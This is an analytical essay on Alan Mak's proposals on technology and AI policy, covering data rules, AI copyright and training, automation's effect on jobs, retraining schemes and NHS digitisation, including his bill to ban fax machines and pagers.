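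Britain already had a Data Protection Act, passed in 1998, so her remark about the lack of a framework was too strong unless she meant one designed for connected devices. But Mak's approach does not solve the problem she identified. He hoped to win public trust by showing people the benefits of technology and consulting them about its ethics, while the users of her dating app would have needed a right to know how it worked. She did not say what the new rights would contain. Mak's later comparison with employment law suggests that he came to share some of her concern. In March 2025, as shadow science secretary, he asked ministers to discuss with technology firms the cost of complying with data protection rules.

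### World standards and advanced AI

Mak also hoped that other countries would copy British rules. He wrote in the pamphlet that Britain could set the "gold-standards" for the law and ethics of the 4IR, just as Greenwich Mean Time became the world's standard in the 19th century. Countries gain from sharing a time standard almost regardless of which city it comes from, but governments may well prefer their own rules on privacy or driverless cars, because those rules determine who pays and who has protection. The ambition also conflicts somewhat with Mak's caution about early limits. A light British standard could reconcile the two, but Britain would still have to write it before its rivals wrote theirs.

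Mak does not discuss whether people could lose control of a very advanced AI system in either the 2016 report or the 2017 pamphlet. In a February 2025 speech in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*, he said the Conservatives had "led the way on developing safe AI" through the first AI Safety Summit and the AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models. He listed the Prime Minister's absence from a later summit among Labour's "eight acts of harm" to science and technology. The first summit and the Institute are the best evidence for his hope of British leadership on standards. But he did not say in the speech whether the Institute should have legal powers, or whether companies should have to test their most advanced models before release.

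In the same month the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah, by then chair of the Commons science committee, that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark said in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government "will bring forward AI legislation".

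Mak asked that month how regulators had enabled AI innovation, and separately how the government would keep AI infrastructure secure and protect users' privacy. Kyle's department replied to the first question that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", such as in a hospital or a bank. Kanishka Narayan took the same position in April 2026 when asked about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous systems, and said the Institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach is close to the flexible regulation that Mak recommended in 2016.

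### Copyright and AI training

Mak's longest-running dispute with Labour over AI rules has been about text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, including to train AI models. An opt-in system requires AI companies to get permission before using a work such as a song or an article, while an opt-out system lets them use it unless the owner has objected. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system in a consultation.

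In his February 2025 speech, Mak called Labour's approach "a total failure". He said that creative industries worth £124 billion a year regarded the proposal as unfit for purpose, and that similar EU rules had left people unsure what counts as a valid objection. He also complained that ministers had not published an impact assessment and that Parliament was debating the Data Bill before the consultation closed. These were reasonable criticisms of the process. James Frith, a Labour MP, replied that the Conservatives had failed to settle the matter while in government.

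Mak would not say which system he preferred. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party asked him whether he opposed the opt-out, Kyle asked him twice, and the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins invited him to clarify his position. He told Kyle, "I am not in government", and told Collins that his party would respond once the consultation closed. Collins said her party opposed an opt-out because small businesses and individual artists would find it hard to use.

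He backed only one remedy in any detail, a Conservative proposal for international technical standards for watermarks. Such standards could help people identify material, but they do not settle whether an AI company needs permission to copy it. He also promised amendments to make the government respond to its consultation faster.

Mak's criticism of the opt-out is a change of emphasis. In 2016 he objected to rules that place the burden on innovators, but an opt-out would move a burden from AI companies to writers and musicians. The speech fits better with another of his 2016 recommendations, strong intellectual property protection. He could not have used an innovation principle to choose a side, since both industries can claim to innovate.

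Hansard's *Wednesday 7th May 2025* (2025) contains a later government concession on process, a new clause promising an economic assessment of four policy options within 12 months of the Bill becoming law. But the government opposed a House of Lords amendment on transparency about the copyrighted works used in AI models. On 22 May, Kyle asked MPs to reject it, in the debate recorded as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025).

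In July Mak asked what discussions ministers had held about a "copyright cleared" collection of British media, an idea from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, that AI companies could license for training. In reply, a minister pointed to a proposed Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural material. This would help owners who want to sell and companies willing to pay, but the law would still have to set rules for material outside the marketplace.

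Mak returned to the subject from the backbenches on 4 February 2026. Hansard's *AI* (2026) records his claim, made without figures, that the failure to resolve uncertainty over copyright was "driving jobs in both AI and the creative industries abroad". Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as science secretary, replied that the government's AI growth zones were creating 15,000 jobs, but that figure does not show whether the uncertainty was causing job losses elsewhere. She said she and the Culture Secretary were meeting both industries to find "a way forward". A year after Mak's earlier speech, the government had still not settled on a rule.

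Mak's claim is plausible for AI companies, which can train models in countries where the law is clearer. But a clear law would not by itself satisfy both industries. AI companies might still train their models abroad if artists had to opt in before their work could be used. If artists had to opt out instead, they might still lose income. Mak criticised the delay in 2026, as he had in 2025, without saying which of these outcomes he would accept.

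## Automation, retraining and public services

Mak wants Britain to adopt AI and robots quickly, but in the 2016 debate he told MPs that machines could cause short-term unemployment, especially in low-paid and low-skilled work. He wanted government to use welfare, education and training to support people until the prosperity he expected arrived.

In *We must prepare workers for the changes that are coming*, the third of his 2017 ConservativeHome articles, Mak accepted much of Elon Musk's warning that this wave of automation will differ from earlier ones. But he took comfort from history, writing that new kinds of work have replaced about half of American jobs every 60 to 90 years and that pay and conditions have improved. He concluded that ministers should help people retrain rather than "prop up failing industries".

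Because 60 to 90 years is longer than a working life, much of that change could have happened as older workers retired and their children took up different trades. A 45-year-old lorry driver can therefore take little comfort from it about his own prospects. Justin Madders, the Labour MP for Ellesmere Port and Neston, said in the 2016 debate that technology creates more jobs than it destroys, though he was arguing for more caution. Mak did not make that claim.

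In the 2016 report, Mak expected any rise in inequality to be "probably limited to the short term" because workers would retrain for the new jobs and education policy would adjust. He also thought returns to people with capital would grow "exponentially" while robots and AI replaced the lowest paid. Retraining might help those workers find new jobs, but it would not change who owns the robots, so the inequality caused by returns to capital could easily last.

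### How many jobs are at risk

In the 2016 report, Mak cited Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation within about twenty years. In the pamphlet he added an estimate by the consultancy PwC that up to 30 per cent of jobs could be at risk by around 2035, and a Bank of England warning about 15 million British jobs.

Frey and Osborne, the Bank of England and PwC all estimated what machines could technically do. They did not forecast redundancies, which also depend on wages, the price of the machines, the law and whether customers want to deal with a person. Frey and Osborne asked experts whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to about 700. The Bank applied much the same method to Britain to reach its figure of 15 million jobs, so the estimates are less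 independent than they look. That figure was nearly half of all British jobs at the time, whereas PwC's 30 per cent would have been about 10 million. Mak gave the two figures in consecutive sentences without mentioning the gap.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers classify whole occupations or the tasks that particular people do. If software can enter invoices and balance accounts, a study of occupations may count every bookkeeper as at risk, while a study of tasks would leave out those who spend most of the week advising clients. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn studied tasks in a 2016 paper for the OECD, and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. Mak's programme would be more feasible at this figure than at the higher one he cites, because a government could plausibly retrain 9 per cent of the workforce. But all these estimates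 predate today's AI models, which can do many tasks that researchers then thought safe.

### Siemens at Amberg

Mak's main evidence that automation need not eliminate jobs is the Siemens plant at Amberg, where productivity reportedly rose by almost 1,000 per cent while the workforce stayed the same size. Each worker therefore produces almost eleven times as much as before. The plant's total output must have grown by the same factor, and Siemens must have found buyers for it. If sales had only doubled, Siemens would have needed fewer than one in five of those workers.

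Amberg was unusually well placed to find buyers because it makes the controllers that run machinery in other automated factories. Few employers sell products that automation makes more popular. An insurance office that became eleven times as productive would be unlikely to receive eleven times as many claims. Mak also leaves out the staff of any competitors that lost orders to Siemens. A plant can automate without cutting its workforce if its market grows as fast as its productivity, but training staff does not make the market grow.

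### Mak's plans for retraining

Mak's main proposal is a National Skills Review, first called the Future Skills Review, at the start of each Parliament. Ministers would examine which skills machines are replacing and whether education and training are preparing people for future jobs. He modelled it on the government's periodic reviews of defence and public spending. The review would oblige ministers to think long term, but a Parliament can last five years. If white-collar jobs became exposed to automation within five to ten years, as the 2016 report suggested, the change might happen between one review and the next.

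He also wanted ministers to look again at lifelong learning accounts, which would give individuals money for training, and at tax credits for employers who train their staff. He gave no sums for either. The accounts seem better suited to automation. A company about to replace its warehouse staff has little reason to train them for another employer, even with a tax credit, but an account would stay with the worker. In the 2016 report he also proposed focusing the welfare system on retraining people who lose their jobs, and called for research into how benefits could help when a whole industry changes.

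The Conservatives' 2017 manifesto promised a National Retraining Scheme for people whose jobs were under threat from technology. After the party lost its majority, Mak asked ministers to explore whether they could still deliver the scheme. From 2019 the government tested an online service that suggested new jobs and courses. In October 2020 it merged the scheme into a broader National Skills Fund, before the scheme had reached the whole country.

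Employers would have to help design any such training. Microsoft's *Bad for them and bad for the UK* describes an event held by Mak's APPG, where Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, said government would fall behind if it ran courses alone. He added that computer science graduates found work easily when an employer had been involved in their course, and did badly otherwise.

### The objections in the 2016 debate

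Several MPs who welcomed Mak's debate were less confident than he was about jobs. According to Parallel Parliament, Madders thought the new wave of automation threatened work of every kind, at a pace that might be "impossible to keep up with". He cited Deloitte estimates that 2.1 million jobs in wholesale and retail had a high chance of automation within 20 years. Deloitte also estimated that automation had already removed 31,000 legal jobs and would remove another 114,000. This is a serious problem for Mak's plan, because retraining works only if there are safer jobs to move into. When the Conservative Tom Tugendhat pointed out that automation had made televisions and food cheaper, Madders replied that people need an income to buy them. He mentioned a universal income and shorter working hours as possible responses.

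Ronnie Cowan, the Scottish National Party MP for Inverclyde, described how the jobs that replaced shipbuilding in his constituency did not last. The government withdrew public funding from shipbuilding in the 1980s, and by 1986 male unemployment in Greenock and Port Glasgow had reached 26 per cent. Margaret Thatcher visited IBM's Greenock plant in 1988 to promote electronics as the successor industry. By the time of Mak's debate, a McDonald's stood where the walls of the Scott Lithgow shipyard had been, and IBM was due to leave the Greenock plant that month.

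Inverclyde was still losing population 30 years after its shipyards closed, which is strong evidence against assuming that job losses are short-term. It is not evidence about automation itself, because robots did not close the shipyards. Mak may be right that subsidies only delay the end of a failing industry, but Cowan's constituents needed new employers as well as new skills, and only Mak's regional investment funds come close to providing those employers.

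Ruth Smeeth, the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent North, feared that post-industrial areas like hers would suffer most because they lacked the resources to retrain people. "Progress may be inevitable, but prosperity is not," she said. She wanted more adult education, better transport and better broadband as part of one long-term plan for the area.

Peter Kyle thought training for the technology sector should begin in primary school because starting after 16 was too late. He also warned that the apprenticeship levy, a charge on large employers, could lead technology companies to spend less on schools. Mak did not respond to these points in his closing speech. In his report two months later, he went some way towards Kyle's position by calling for digital skills early in the curriculum and for schools not to neglect creative skills. That would help children, but not the adults Madders, Cowan and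 Smeeth were worried about.

### White-collar jobs, ten years on

In the 2016 report Mak relayed a forecast by "proponents of the 4IR" that AI would expose mid-skill white-collar jobs to automation within five to ten years. The forecast was largely right about exposure. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AI models had progressed from language to coding, data analysis and increasingly mathematics, so the range of work they could in theory affect was very large (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

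Mak was less accurate about who would be affected. He expected low-skilled and low-paid workers to suffer most, and high-skilled and creative work to be fairly safe. Narayan said highly paid, white-collar and knowledge jobs appeared the most exposed, along with sectors that employ many women.

The figures have not shown the "dramatic re-alignment of the labour market" that Mak thought could follow. Narayan said there were no signs of net job losses in the UK, and no systematic pattern by age, gender or region. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, a written answer from June 2026, Department for Business and Trade ministers said there was "limited conclusive evidence AI is reducing employment".

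This is the view of ministers who want businesses to adopt AI, and a net figure doesn't show what happens to individual workers. If companies cut 50,000 office jobs while care homes create 50,000 new ones, total employment stays the same, but many of the office workers may be out of work or earning less. Still, the evidence so far fits Mak's optimism better than Madders's fear of unemployment that would make the 1980s "seem like a golden age". Mak's remedy remains untested, because Britain has not yet had to retrain large numbers of people who lost their jobs to AI.

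Madders, now a member of the committee, asked Narayan what the government's AI and future of work unit had done since a press release in January. Narayan said it had become the AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, and was using private companies' data to track AI's effect on jobs in real time. That should reveal job losses much sooner than a review once per Parliament, though someone would still have to decide what colleges should teach.

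The government's main training promise is also much larger than anything Mak proposed. In February 2026, according to Hansard, Liz Kendall acknowledged that AI "will also displace jobs" and said the government would "upskill 10 million workers by 2030", with free AI skills for all. Mak never set a number or a deadline. But teaching people to use AI mainly helps those whose jobs are changing, whereas the National Retraining Scheme was meant for people whose jobs might disappear. A lorry driver whose employer buys driverless lorries, for example, needs a different occupation.

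Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the committee that the economy would gain about £7.5 billion if the training made 10 million people 1 per cent more productive. The 1 per cent is an assumption. Dan Aldridge, the Labour MP for Weston-super-Mare, complained that the government had no way of adapting its training to the needs of different places. Smeeth had said something similar ten years earlier. McDougall pointed to Barnsley, where ministers are trying out combined public and private support.

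### From the back office to the front line

Mak also hoped automation would help pay for public services without higher taxes or a larger deficit. In the pamphlet he suggested a Conservative pledge that, "once the deficit has been eliminated", every administrative post lost to automation in the public sector would mean more money for doctors, nurses, police officers and teachers. The government has borrowed every year since, so the pledge would not yet have taken effect, and the Treasury could have kept the savings.

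By May 2018 the condition had gone. Mak (2018), in *Powerful Patients, Paperless Systems*, a report for the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, made ten recommendations for the NHS:

1. Digitise all patient records.
2. Give all doctors and nurses a secure digital messaging system.
3. Build on the planned NHS App, so that patients can see their records and book services in one place.
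4. Put an NHS Kitemark, or logo of approval, on approved health apps.
5. Extend regional data hubs for research to the whole population of England.
6. Organise digital specialisms in a "hub and spoke" model, so that new technology reaches everyone.
7. Retrain doctors and nurses to use new technology.
8. Reinvest every pound saved from back-office automation in front-line services.
9. Spend more on research and staff training as the NHS budget rises.
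10. Replace Healthcare UK, which promotes British healthcare abroad, with a commercial arm called NHS Worldwide.

Mak wanted every interaction within the NHS to be digital by 2028. He preferred a series of linked changes with several suppliers to one central project. Labour had tried a central project from 2002 with its National Programme for IT, which MPs later expected to cost more than £10 billion even though the government had largely dismantled it.

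He proposed that the data hubs let researchers use anonymised records unless the patient had opted out. He accepted an opt-out more readily here than in his later attacks on Labour's copyright plans, perhaps because he thought medical research would save lives. He acknowledged the risk to consent. The Information Commissioner had found that 1.6 million patients did not know enough about how DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital trust were using their data to test an app.

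### The fax and pager bill

On 26 February 2019 Mak asked the Commons for leave to introduce a bill banning fax machines and pagers from the NHS. In Hansard's *National Health Service (Prohibition of Fax Machines and Pagers)* (2019), he says the NHS still had about 8,000 fax machines and more than 100,000 pagers, a tenth of the world's total. His co-sponsors included Wes Streeting, who later became Labour's Health Secretary. MPs agreed without a vote, but the bill made no further progress and lapsed at the end of the session.

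In December 2018 Hancock, who was Health Secretary by then, told the NHS to stop buying fax machines and to phase them out by the end of March 2020. A few days before Mak's speech, he announced that most pagers would go by the end of 2021, though hospitals could keep some for emergencies. Mak's report came before both instructions, so he may have influenced them. Parallel Parliament's *National Health Service (Prohibition of Fax Machines and Pagers) Bill 2017-19* carries a note that the Health Secretary "enacted" its substance anyway, which is too strong because neither instruction was a law.

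On his website, Mak describes the NHS App as the first of his recommendations to get the go-ahead, but his own report says that Jeremy Hunt, Hancock's predecessor, had already promised it. The app went live at the end of 2018. By November 2023, 90 per cent of NHS trusts in England had electronic patient records. Mak wanted trusts to be able to share records easily, which having an electronic system does not guarantee.

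### Saving time and saving money

Some of the savings Mak describes would free up cash, so that a hospital that no longer pays to store paper can spend the money on nurses. St Helens and Knowsley, a hospital trust in north-west England, spent £1.2 million on moving its records to an electronic system and says it has saved £1.4 million a year since. Mak put the cost of paper storage across NHS trusts at up to £200 million a year.

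Most of the savings Mak claimed for replacing pagers were in staff time. In a trial at West Suffolk Hospital, a messaging app called Medic Bleep saved nurses more than 20 minutes a shift and doctors about 50. The trust valued this at £4.5 million a year and said it was like gaining 18 nurses and 18 junior doctors. Mak (2019) wrote in *To be fit for the future the health service must axe the fax and the pager* that England's 227 trusts could together save more than £1 billion a year this way and redirect it to front-line services.

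The hospital still has to pay the nurses and doctors whose time it has saved. Patients benefit because the same staff can provide more care, but the trust does not have an extra £4.5 million to spend. It could turn the saved time into cash only by employing fewer nurses and doctors, and Mak wants more of them. The valuation is also puzzling because it comes to £125,000 for each of the 36 staff, far more than a typical nurse or junior doctor earned. The national figure is roughly West Suffolk's saving multiplied by 227, which assumes every trust is the same size and does the same work.

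Digital services can also add to costs. Mak praised GP at Hand, which offers video appointments and grew from 2,500 patients to nearly 25,000 in under a year. In a footnote, he cites a report that the local NHS could have to spend an extra £10.6 million to keep funding it.

Cutting administrative posts does free up money spent on salaries, so Mak's pledge makes more sense there. But the NHS would first have to pay for the software and any redundancies, and the state might have to support and retrain the clerks, as Mak recommends. If every pound saved goes to the front line, the money for these costs has to come from somewhere else. The pledge would also be hard to enforce, because ministers could hand over all the savings and then increase the front-line budget by less than they had planned.
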